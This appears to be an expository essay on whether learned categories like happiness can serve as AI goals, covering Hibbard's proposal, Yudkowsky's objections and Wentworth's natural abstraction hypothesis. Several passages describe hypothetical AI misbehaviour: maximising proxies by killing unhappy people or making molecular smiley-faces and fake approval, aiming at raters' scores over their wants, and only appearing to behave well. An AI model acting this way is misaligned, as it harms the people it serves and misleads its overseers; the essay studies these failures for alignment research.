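# Whether categories learned without reference to human values can serve as goals for AI

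## Learned categories and what it means to make one a goal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the periodical *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed a way to give safe motives to machines far more intelligent than people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more capable ones as their "innate emotional values", which would reinforce behaviour that made people happy and discourage behaviour that made them unhappy. Hibbard preferred this to rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics because, he argued, laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply.

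Under the plan, the machines would also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and would treat those predictions as values. Hibbard warned against reducing everything to one number, such as average human happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children. Hibbard restated the plan in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* and judged that relatively simple machines should have little difficulty learning to recognise happiness.

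The proposal takes a category that one machine learned from examples and makes it the goal of a more powerful machine. It is an open question whether a category that works for recognising things also works as a goal. It is also unclear whether the learning has to draw on human values, or whether groupings that a system finds in raw data would be enough.

A category here is a rule, explicit or learned, that sorts things into members and non-members. Machine learning researchers often call it a "concept". A category is a goal target when engineers build or train an AI to bring about instances of it.

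### Learning with labels and without

In supervised learning, a person marks each example as in or out of a category, and an algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the marks. In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), someone marks 2, 14 and 8 as members and 3, 23 and 9 as non-members. The rules "even numbers" and "the numbers 2, 8 and 14 and nothing else" fit these marks equally well, though the first is the more obvious guess.

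The number of rules that fit a given set of examples grows very fast with the number of attributes. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, borrows a textbook example in which four attributes describe a day: the sky, with three possible values, and temperature, humidity and wind, with two each. That allows 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day, and 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways of dividing them into good and bad days for tennis. Unless the learner sees all 24 kinds, the examples alone cannot single out one division, so a learning algorithm needs a built-in preference for some rules over others, called an inductive bias. This preference is usually for simple rules.

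Hibbard's recogniser of happiness could be trained on labelled examples. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) quotes a passage from his 2004 paper that names supervised learning as a way to build a fixed version of the recogniser.

Unlabelled learning uses data that nobody has marked with categories. Its most familiar form is clustering, which groups data by similarity or shared statistical structure. Suppose a perch with a built-in scale records the weights of several hundred small birds, and nobody notes their species. The weights bunch around 20 grams and around 30 grams. A two-group mixture model treats every weight as a draw from one of two bell curves, A and B, each with its own centre, spread and share of the total. To fit the model, an algorithm starts with a rough guess at the curves and calculates the probability that each bird came from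 A or from B. It then recalculates each curve from all the weights, counting each bird in proportion to its probability of having come from that curve. It repeats these two steps until the curves stop changing.

Say they settle at 20 and 30 grams, with equal shares and a standard deviation of 3 grams each. The probability that a bird of weight *x* belongs to the heavier group is then

P(B | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*x* − 25)/9)).

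A 20-gram bird has a probability of about 0.4% of belonging to the heavier group, a 25-gram bird 50%, and a 27-gram bird about 90%. A cruder method, k-means, would put each bird wholly in the group with the nearer centre. Both methods place the boundary near 25 grams without using any labels for the birds. Yudkowsky describes good categories in general in a similar way, as simple boundaries around regions where the data are unusually dense.

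### Categories as directions inside a network

A large language model learns its categories less directly. In pretraining, the long first phase of its training, it processes a great deal of text and predicts the next word, or piece of a word, at each point. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The network turns each stretch of text into a long list of numbers, called its activations, which you can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training moves these points so that they make the next word easier to predict.

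*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) explains why next-token prediction should produce categories. Its smallest example uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Plant names complete some openings, such as "The organism that uses sunlight for food is", and animal names complete others. These sentences can be represented as a table with a row for each word, a column for each opening, and a 1 wherever the word can follow the opening. Singular value decomposition, S = UΣVᵀ, splits the column-centred table S into separate patterns, and Σ ranks them by how much of the table each accounts for. The top pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals.

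The network never builds this table, but in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's mathematical model of training, the word vectors come to approximately match U√Σ, up to a rotation, so each pattern becomes a direction in the network's internal space. Patterns with larger values in Σ emerge earlier in training. The categories "plant" and "animal" come from the record of which words follow which openings and are not part of the training objective. The result relies on the simplifying assumption that every word and every context can take whatever vector suits it best, while a real network has to compute those vectors from its input.

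The standard example of such a direction is gender. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" points in roughly the same direction as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how closely such differences align using the cosine of the angle between them, α, which equals 1 when they are parallel. In real networks α seldom reaches 1, and it levelled off well below 1 in an image network that Yang et al. trained on pictures of simple coloured shapes.

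The shortfall causes errors in practice. Researchers usually read a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks how far along the direction a point lies. Yang and colleagues show that when a probe that learned to tell squares from circles on red shapes only is used on blue ones, its error rate is approximately Φ(−α*d*/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *d* is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ is the spread of the blue points along the probe's direction. The error rate therefore rises as α falls.

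Some categories do not take the form of a single direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list exceptions such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They also describe a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes that looked for black and white discs were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that looked for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. The network had a category for the state of the board, but it was slightly different from the one the researchers first looked for. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about directions has a definite meaning only when the model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature are specified.

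In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a direction for happiness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write stories in which a character feels each emotion. To get the direction for "happy", they averaged the model's activations over the happy stories, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and removed some patterns that also appear in neutral text. The direction responded to a message about a daughter's first steps, which names no emotion. When the researchers used k-means to sort all 171 directions into ten groups, joy and excitement were in one group and sadness and grief in another.

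The researchers used emotion words to help find the directions, but those words were not labels in the model's original training. Still, Sonnet 4.5 is not a pure example of learning by prediction, because Anthropic had also trained it to behave as a helpful assistant.

### Describing with a category and pursuing it

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model with these directions by adding them to the activations while the network ran. When they added the "blissful" direction at the words describing an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. A learned category can therefore affect what a system chooses as well as represent its input. But steering only shifts the system's preferences, whereas a category becomes a goal when the system searches for actions whose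 results it would classify as belonging to that category.

A learned category gives each outcome *x* a score *c*(*x*), which may differ from the score *c*\*(*x*) that its designers intended. When people use the category to describe the world, they sort cases that come from outside, and engineers can check it by measuring how often *c* and *c*\* disagree on cases from some ordinary source. A system that pursues the category creates cases instead. It picks whichever available outcome has the highest *c*, so the result depends on the value of *c*\* at that one outcome. If the ordinary source never produces anything like that outcome, a low average error on ordinary cases gives no assurance about it.

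In the bird example, the formula for P(B | *x*) keeps rising with weight, so it would assign a three-kilogram goose to the "30-gram species" with a probability indistinguishable from 1. This doesn't matter when counting small birds, because no goose lands on the perch. But a system whose goal was to produce things with the highest possible probability of belonging to group B would make the heaviest thing it could. Engineers could instead score outcomes by how typical they are of curve B, but then anything weighing exactly 30 grams would get the top score, including a pebble. Real goals would involve much richer categories than a single weight, and how much that richness helps is disputed.

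Hibbard's own warning about averages has the same structure. Average happiness describes a population reasonably well, but as a goal it can reward getting rid of the unhappy. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, extends the worry to a machine that recognises smiles exactly as a person would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but with more power it could produce them in other ways. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, responded to Yudkowsky's best-known image, a galaxy full of molecule-sized smiley faces, by arguing that a machine clever enough to do that could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

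A learned category can differ from the intended one in two ways. It can include things it should exclude (false positives), as when an emotion recogniser classifies an actor's smile as happiness. It can also exclude things it should include (false negatives), such as a contented person with a blank face. Once the category is a goal, one kind of error can do much more harm than the other.

Either kind of error becomes harder to foresee under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it later meets or creates. Yudkowsky retells an old story of this, which he could never trace to a source and which may be untrue. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then tested it on 100 more that they had held back. It classified every one correctly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than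 chance, because the researchers' tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and their photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The held-back photographs had the same flaw, so testing on them could not reveal it.

A system that pursues a category can itself cause the kind of shift that came from outside in the tank story, because its actions change which cases exist. Hibbard saw part of this problem by 2004. In the passage he quoted in his 2006 message, he wrote that a fixed recogniser would be less safe in a world that machine intelligence was changing. He proposed one that keeps learning, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises.

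### Three meanings of "without reference to human values"

Learning a category "without reference to human values" may mean any of three things. It may mean that the system had no human labels, so nobody marked the examples as in or out. It may mean that the system had no human data, so it learned from something other than what people wrote, said or chose. Or it may refer to the category itself, and mean that its true boundary does not depend on what humans care about.

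The last of these is a property of the category, regardless of the training. A value-laden category is one whose boundary nobody can reliably find without knowing what people want or care about. *Value laden*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that has to cure cancer without any important side effects. If the cure raises a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, this probably matters little. If it raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's mood, most people would think it matters a lot. Both are small changes in blood chemistry, and nobody could tell from the chemistry alone which one is important. "Poison" may be another such category, since people who agree about everything vodka does to the body can still disagree about whether to call it a poison. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an index to the same reference work, uses the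 term "Humean degree of freedom" for a part of a concept's boundary that depends on human values in this way.

A value-free category has a boundary that one can find from facts about the world alone. Photographs that contain a tank are a fair example, although the boundary is less clear for tanks in museums and scrapyards.

The three meanings come apart, as these cases show.

| Category and how a system learns it | No human labels? | No human data? | Boundary independent of what humans care about? |
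|---|---|---|---|
| Two bird species, from an automatic scale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tanks, from photographs that people took and marked | No | No | Yes |
| Happiness, from predicting human text | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Important side effects, from blood measurements alone | Yes | Yes | No |

Value-laden categories may be learnable. People care more about their moods than their hormone levels, and a system with the right evidence could learn this fact about them. Human text is full of such evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing the frustration helps a model predict the customer's next words. What people care about has shaped the text before training begins. A language model that separates happiness from misery without labels therefore shows what a system can learn from human writing, but not whether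 a system that had never processed any would draw the line in the same place.

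## The view that the boundaries of important categories depend on human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a system with no information about what people want would draw the boundary of happiness in a different place than people do. One of his examples is a person whose pleasure centre is permanently stimulated by electrodes. By many measurements this person resembles a happy one, but whether people call the state "true happiness" tends to depend on whether they think it is a good way to live. In 2008 Yudkowsky called categories that depend on values in this way "unnatural categories". He thought that moral argument exists to draw and redraw their boundaries, and he didn't consider them worthless or arbitrary.

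Two arguments support this view, and one is much stronger than the other. The first is based on the number of categories that fit a set of examples, and the second on considerations that had no effect on the examples.

### Counting the categories that fit the examples

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky applies the arithmetic of the tennis example to pictures. A 256 × 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A category either includes or excludes each image, so there are 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) possible categories.

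Suppose a trainer labels *n* different images. The labels determine only how the category treats those images, so 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − *n*) categories still fit. For any image outside the training set, each remaining category that includes it can be paired with one that excludes it and agrees about all the other images. Exactly half of the remaining categories therefore include the new image, however large *n* is. A learner that treated them all as equally likely would learn nothing about images it had not seen, and would need labels for all 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ images to identify the category.

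Real learners do better because they have an inductive bias. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning depends almost entirely on this bias, which may differ from the trainers' own.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two small datasets. The training set has three smiles marked as positive and eight negatives: frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later the AI, by now a superintelligence, meets eleven unmarked items. One is another smile, two are "molecular smiley-faces" (microscopic arrangements of matter in the shape of a smiley), and the other eight are frowns, cats, galaxies and nanofactories (machines that build things molecule by molecule). If any rule is allowed, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways to mark the new items, all compatible with the training set. Yudkowsky compares a rule that marks only the new smile as positive with one that also marks the molecular smiley-faces as positive.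 These rules differ on only two of the eleven new items. They agree on all the training data, so a trainer who checked only that data could not tell which rule the AI had learned.

The argument applies to tanks and horses as much as to happiness, so it can't show that value-laden categories are especially hard to learn. It also relies on how many categories fit the data, and doesn't establish how likely a given learner is to choose a bad one. For this reason, some critics think the success of modern networks refutes it.

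Better data or a better learner could deal with the smiley-face example, because the trainer already knows the right answer and has only failed to communicate it. A trainer who thought of molecular smiley-faces could include some as negative examples, and any rule that accepted them would no longer fit the data. A learner whose biases were close enough to a person's might get the case right without being shown it.

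### Considerations that leave no trace in the examples

When a trainer labels a photograph as positive, the label gives information about whatever the trainer was paying attention to. Yudkowsky describes the intended category as casting a shadow on the training data. He also argues that some considerations that will matter later cast no shadow on it.

Yudkowsky's main case is Terri Schiavo, an American woman who lived for fifteen years with severe brain damage. She could breathe but was fed through a tube, and her husband and parents fought in court over whether doctors should remove it. Yudkowsky imagines training an AI on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece and then asking it whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to think about a body that keeps breathing after most of the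 brain has gone.

In a world without hospitals, the rules "the body breathes" and "the brain can still support thought" would agree about who is alive in practically every case, because a person whose brain could no longer support thought would soon die. Both rules would fit even an endless collection of correctly labelled pictures from that world. A cleverer learner could notice that the rules give different answers in Schiavo's case, but it couldn't tell from the labels which to follow.

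This is a deeper problem than the one with the smiley-faces. Anyone shown a molecular smiley-face would know at once that it was not what they meant, but many people shown Schiavo's case had to work out an answer, and they came to different conclusions.

Yudkowsky argues that the boundary of "poison" depends on human values, even though there is a test for it. Examining hemlock and cyanide alongside carrots and water would not show what the two poisons have in common, but giving a substance to a person shows whether it kills them. The result depends on what counts as dying. Suppose that one poison destroys a kidney, while another destroys nearly all of the brain and spares only what keeps the body breathing in a hospital. Most people would call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal. Each destroys an organ, and a person could predict what either will do to the body without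 distinguishing "dangerous" from "fatal". In Yudkowsky's view, people draw the distinction there because they care much more about brains than about kidneys.

A learner can also be confidently wrong about such cases. Suppose programmers train an AI on examples of what is and isn't a person, and none of the examples is a cryonically suspended brain, which is the brain of someone who has died, kept very cold in the hope of reviving them. In most physical respects, such as movement, warmth and response to touch, it is more like a rock than a living person. The simplest rule that fits the examples may well put the probability that it is a person close to zero. In that case, an AI that asks for help only when it is unsure wouldn't ask about the brain. Somebody who wanted above all to avoid harming people would give the brain the benefit of the doubt out of concern for what might be lost, and no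 measurement of the brain would reveal that concern.

The category "important side effect" raises a similar difficulty even for an AI that understands biology very well. Its model of the body would have compact concepts for thyroid hormone and serotonin, but not for "changes that patients would mind". Somebody would have to define that set using concepts the model does have, and the definition could be very long. "Any impact at all" might be much shorter to define, which is why some proposals use it instead. An "adequate" computer simulation of a person's brain is hard to define for the same reason. Tiny differences almost certainly grow in a brain, because it is almost certainly chaotic, so no simulation will match the original exactly. Some of the resulting differences are trivial and others amount to psychosis. Deciding which simulations are good enough requires knowing which differences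 matter.

#### What happens to an ordinary category when it becomes a goal

Yudkowsky extends the argument to categories that nobody would normally think of as moral. Most people have no deep feelings about paperclips. If they wonder whether an odd object is a paperclip, they can try it on some paper and learn all they wanted to know. But suppose someone values paperclips for their own sake and trains an AI to make them, with staples and glue sticks as near misses. The AI then considers making paperclip shapes a few molecules across. Trying these on paper wouldn't settle whether to make them, because this person doesn't value paperclips for holding paper together. The answer depends on whether the person would count the tiny shapes as real paperclips, which they may never have thought about.

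If this view is right, whether a category is value-laden depends partly on how it is used. People can usually leave a category's boundary vague, because most cases they meet are clear and they can invent a new category for strange ones. But when an AI has the category as its goal, what it makes depends on where the boundary lies. Even the boundary of "tank", which is fairly factual when an army is counting enemy vehicles, could become contentious if an AI had to produce as many tanks as possible and began to consider very small ones.

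#### Which evidence would help

The argument from missing considerations is strong against learning a category by looking for a rule in examples that people have sorted. It is also strong against learning the category's boundary from value-free facts alone, since a complete description of Schiavo's body would not settle the disagreement about her.

It is much weaker against a system that also learns from human text. Court records, philosophy books and newspaper columns about Schiavo contain much evidence about how people weigh a breathing body against a lost mind. If such a system succeeded, it would still be relying on information about human values, so its success would not count against Yudkowsky's claim.

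Some cases will be new to everyone, and for those the best a learner could do is predict where people's moral reasoning would lead. Yudkowsky concluded that a solution has to go beyond both labelled examples and definitions written by hand. In his 2006 correspondence with Hibbard, he said that this line of thought leads to "coherent extrapolated volition", his proposal that an AI should work from what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If people would still disagree under those conditions, there may be no single boundary for the AI to find.

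### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard thought it was contradictory to suppose that an AI could control the galaxy but could not tell a smiley face from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky had treated his proposal as if it were the army's failed tank detector. He had proposed reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour. He regarded it as a general framework that many algorithms could fit, and he counted evolution and the scientific method as instances of it.

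Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart does not determine which is a positive example. Any two different image files differ in at least one pixel, and a trivial program can detect the difference. But a 65,536-pixel image has no 65,537th bit that marks it as a positive example. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could distinguish a molecular smiley-face from a smiling person, but denied that this would make it classify them as its designers wished.

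He used the tank story again to make the point. A network the size of a planet, trained on the same photographs, could still have learned to detect clouds. If the researchers had wanted a cloud detector, a slightly different algorithm might have learned to detect tanks from the same photographs and labels, and they would have thought that network stupid too. He suggested that people measure stupidity by the distance from what they themselves had in mind. In his message to Hibbard he added that an AI is its code, not a separate reader of the code who can reject instructions that look wrong. The learned classifier is the part of the AI that determines what counts as success.

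Hibbard accepted part of this. When Yudkowsky suggested replacing "recognise as accurately as any human" with "classify in the same way humans do", Hibbard agreed the new wording was better. He then argued that people must broadly agree about classifications to understand one another, and that almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley-face is not a human being. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to match this consensus if it was rewarded for agreeing with people.

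This answer is reasonable where a consensus exists, but it depends heavily on the reward. Intelligence lets the machine predict how people would classify something, but only the reward makes it use that prediction as its goal. Hibbard also acknowledged that people disagree about ambiguous cases and that no machine could match everybody. Schiavo's case is one of these, so an appeal to consensus cannot resolve it.

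Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a related objection in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He thought rewarding an AI for happy faces was a bad idea because the goal was too shallow, but he also held that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. He wrote that a superintelligence might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it mistook faces for happy people.

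Yudkowsky answered that there is no single deep abstraction for any one thing. An apple is a red object, a product of evolution and a commodity with a price, and a learner could group it with other things on any of these grounds. He also pointed out that Legg's objection counts against Hibbard's plan, because a machine rewarded for smiles will keep pursuing them even if it understands that smiles and happiness are different.

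#### Learning the category from human agreement

Hibbard had already revised his plan in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004). In this version, the recogniser keeps learning from people's agreement, while separate processes learn how to act in the world. Happiness, as the recogniser identifies it, reinforces what those processes do. Hibbard wanted long-term happiness to weigh heavily so that the machine would not chase momentary pleasure. He also suggested counting the dead as maximally unhappy, so that the machine could not gain by killing miserable people.

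By 2006 Hibbard had repudiated hard-wired recognition and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence based on the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions, because the revised machine would still need a category for "a person agreeing" and could get that category wrong in the same way. It might produce molecular loudspeakers that emit sounds of approval, much as the 2001 machine might produce molecular smiley-faces. In *Magical Categories* he describes many things that the machine classifies as programmers, all saying that hydrogen atoms are happy, since hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

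The revision is also circular, which makes this worse. The recogniser determines who counts as a person, and agreement from those it counts then trains the recogniser. If it wrongly counts something as a person, that thing's agreement can help reinforce the mistake.

Hibbard's design has one advantage, which is that people can correct errors the original trainers did not foresee, but how much this helps depends on when the errors appear. Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard that a young AI cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody frowns at it for making them. By the time it can, a vast number of smiley-faces would outweigh its programmers' frowns. Correction would work better if the machine's abilities grew slowly enough for people to catch each new kind of mistake while it was still small.

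Yudkowsky thought that two habits made the problem look easier than it is. People underestimate how complicated their own concepts are, because they don't notice the values and reasoning that set the boundaries. They also search for plans by their own standards, so a plan they would never consider seems too stupid for any intelligent machine to adopt.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In 2022 Yudkowsky described the inner workings of AI systems as almost entirely alien. Two years later, in an exchange with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, he suggested that the degree of difference depends on the kind of concept. He expected an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well where they are used only to predict the natural world, and said he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of the electron. He expected more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things,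 and the most in what he called "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings as well as on facts about the environment.

His example was "easy to understand", because how easy a proof is to follow depends on the mind following it. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no such concept, or might sort problems by which of its own methods work on them. Yudkowsky said that human values are heavily reflective, as is corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down). Much of what people want does concern their own states, such as freedom from pain and some control over their own futures.

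This is another reason the boundaries of value-laden categories are hard to find. A person learning what someone else means by "suffering" can draw on having a similar brain, but an AI with a different design would have to infer the meaning from observation.

An AI may still be able to work out such a concept from the outside, because the internals of a human mind are facts about the world too. Wentworth replied about eighteen months later that an AI would probably not use "easy to understand" about itself the way people do. But it might need the concept of "easy for a human to understand" to predict humans, and engineers might then be able to use that concept, provided they did not expect the AI to care about it automatically. He also doubted that corrigibility is really reflective. Yudkowsky's observation is a good reason not to expect an AI to share human concepts simply because it has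 a mind, but it doesn't show that an AI that studies people would fail to learn them.

### Whether evaluative terms have a shape

Philosophers had a similar dispute about ethics well before anyone applied it to machines. It starts from supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other respect. If one act is cruel and another is not, something else about them must be different. John McDowell argued in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) that this principle could hold even if no neutral description picked out all the cruel acts and only those. Someone who didn't understand cruelty could then memorise a list of cruel acts, each described in neutral terms, and have no idea how to continue it. Simon Blackburn called this idea "shapelessness".

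Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, collects examples philosophers have used to support this view. Margaret Little's examples of cruelty are kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. It is hard to say what these share, and why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the idea of cruelty. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing her might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has also just hurt her feelings, it might be kinder to share the chocolate after all. Further details could keep reversing the verdict indefinitely.

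Väyrynen separates the claim that cruel acts share no pattern that can be described neutrally from the weaker claim that no neutral description is part of what "cruel" means. Only the stronger claim matters for a learner, since a machine could pick out all the cruel acts without knowing what the word means. If the stronger claim is true, a system trained only on neutral descriptions of acts, each marked "cruel" or "not cruel", would have no neutral similarity to use in classifying new acts. It could be right about every act in its training data and still be wrong about the next. However, there is little evidence for the stronger claim. McDowell said only that supervenience does not rule it out, and Väyrynen found no direct positive argument for it in the literature.

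Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith rejected shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from the way neutral information changes moral judgements. We may think someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we hear that this saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also caused many more deaths. People learn to make such judgements from a finite number of cases and then apply the same words to new situations. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless the cases had a pattern that people could pick up.

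They also argue that shapelessness violates the platitude that a term applies to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication* defends the thesis against this charge without claiming to prove it. If the platitude guaranteed only that identical situations get identical verdicts, it would be little use to a learner, who hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. The argument from learning is more useful because it implies that some finite system, namely a human brain, can generalize from old cases to new ones.

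People can learn the pattern, but other learners might not. A child who learns "cruel" from a few dozen cases shares most of its inductive biases with the adults who teach it. The child can also feel pain and embarrassment, so it has some idea of what it is like to be left out of a party. By the counting argument, countless other patterns fit the same cases, and a machine with different biases might learn one of those instead.

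Both sides may therefore be partly right. If human judgements come from finite brains, some rule maps a neutral description of an act to what people would say about it. The rule might be extremely long, and it might depend on the reactions of the people judging. A system could then discover it by studying acts together with people's responses to them, but not by studying the acts alone. This is very close to Yudkowsky's position on value-laden categories, and it still allows those categories to be learned.

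Väyrynen raises a different difficulty with using shapelessness to show that values are special. Many terms unrelated to value seem to be shapeless in the same way. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" in independent terms. In biology, a body part can keep its role in development even when the underlying genes change, so a list of genes may not identify it. If "horse" cannot be defined without using the idea of a horse, then the lack of an independent definition for "cruel" is not unusual.

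The comparison is encouraging for machine learning, since image recognition systems learn to identify horses in photographs without anyone giving them a definition. A category can therefore be learnable from examples even if it is impossible to define. This does not refute the argument from Schiavo's case, which is about considerations that people had never had to apply when they produced the examples.

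## The view that the world itself supplies the categories

A network can learn a category for trees even if nobody has ever labelled a tree for it. The researcher John Wentworth thinks this happens because the category comes from the world more than from the learner. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that complicated physical things have small summaries, called natural abstractions, that are enough for most predictions about the rest of the world. It also holds that a wide range of learners, including people and AI systems, will settle on roughly the same summaries.

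The hypothesis offers an answer to the counting argument, because the number of categories that fit the data hardly matters if nearly all of them are useless to any learner with limited memory. If the hypothesis also covers what people value, an AI might contain the right category before anyone tried to teach it, and its designers would only have to select it. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether this could happen if AI developers kept using their existing methods. He thought it was plausible but not likely.

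### Why prediction alone does not pick out trees

Wentworth imagines a simulation of some people that tracks every molecule in their bodies. It could predict anything they would say or do, so it would contain all the facts about their values, just as the people themselves do. But to use those values as a goal, someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules amount to a person valuing something. Wentworth calls this specification the "embedding" of values in the model and argues that better predictions would not supply it.

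A complete list of the molecules in a forest and their positions also doesn't mark where any tree begins or ends. Yet researchers have found networks in which a single neuron, or a single direction in the space of activations, responds to trees. The simulation shows that good prediction doesn't require such a neuron or direction, so some other feature of the networks must explain why they have one. Wentworth concluded that this feature must be fairly common, because networks with different designs and different training data also have such neurons or directions.

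His explanation is that these networks keep the information that is relevant far away. The exact position of a cell in a tree trunk slightly affects the surrounding air, but the random motion of air molecules drowns out that effect long before it reaches an observer. The tree's height and the shape of its crown still make a difference further away. A summary of such facts is a natural abstraction if it contains everything about the tree that is relevant to anything far away, and if it stays much the same whichever faraway things one considers. The molecular simulation doesn't need a summary because it carries every detail forward, but a real network has far too little capacity to do that.

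The clearest case is a gas. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer who starts with even a tiny error soon loses track of them. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), one of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his research, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the container remain useful for prediction. A superintelligence would be left with the same three quantities. Trees are a less clear case, because a careful observer might learn a tree's age or health from its bark. A better learner could therefore have reasons to sort trees more finely than people do.

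### From trees to human values

Wentworth argues that human values could still be a natural abstraction even though they are a messy collection of drives and rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is also a jumble of parts produced by evolution, and "tree" is still a good summary of it. In his view, the untidiness inside a thing doesn't matter as long as its effects on distant things have a short description.

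Wentworth then argued that "human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason as "tree", because it summarises whatever about one person is relevant to people far away. He also argued that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. The summary of a tree divides approximately into components, one of which is the branching pattern, and he expected the summary of a human to divide in the same way, with values as one component. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values. His largest doubt was about how to treat properties of abstract objects, as opposed to the objects themselves.

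The second step is much weaker than the first. People's values affect distant things, such as prices and elections, but only in combination with their beliefs, habits and opportunities. A network could predict most of these effects from a summary of how people behave, without separating what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Some parts of the boundary have also never affected anything. For example, nobody in ancient Greece had a view about life support that could have influenced distant events, so a summary of what influenced those events would leave out that part of the boundary.

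#### Feedback that selects a category already present

A network can represent values without pursuing them. In the second stage of Wentworth's scenario, engineers train the system on feedback about what people want, but such feedback is always a proxy. If people rate an AI's answers, for example, the system could learn to aim at what they want or at whatever makes them give a high rating. Aiming at high ratings fits the feedback better because it also accounts for the raters' errors.

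Wentworth suggests that poor data might help. Suppose the system starts from a pretrained network with a simple representation of human values, and the ratings are so noisy that it can't work out how the raters go wrong. It can then score well by using that representation directly as a stand-in for the ratings, and it has little to gain from modeling the rating process.

This needs data good enough to point towards values but too poor to reveal how people produced it, and Wentworth warned that such data might not exist. He expected most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would expose the difference. Developers could keep trying objectives and discard the systems that behaved badly, but this would also favour systems that only appeared to behave well. He considered such deception, intended or not, the most likely way for the plan to fail.

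He gave the second stage a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded. Multiplying that by the first stage's 70% gives 7–14%, which matches his overall short-term figure of about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that. Even so, he thought success by this route would be especially valuable. An AI with a basically correct model of human values could design its successors without passing on ever larger errors, although nobody could be sure in advance that its model was correct.

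These are one person's guesses from 2020, and *Alignment By Default* does not derive them from data. The argument also leaves "summary" vague, and Wentworth has spent much of the time since trying to make it precise.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the most developed version of this view in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and make identical predictions about them. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that neither observes directly. The two latents might be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

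Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the two parts are independent once Λ is known:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that each part on its own is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | *X*₁) = H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. When there are more than two parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that one can recover Λ after leaving out any single part.

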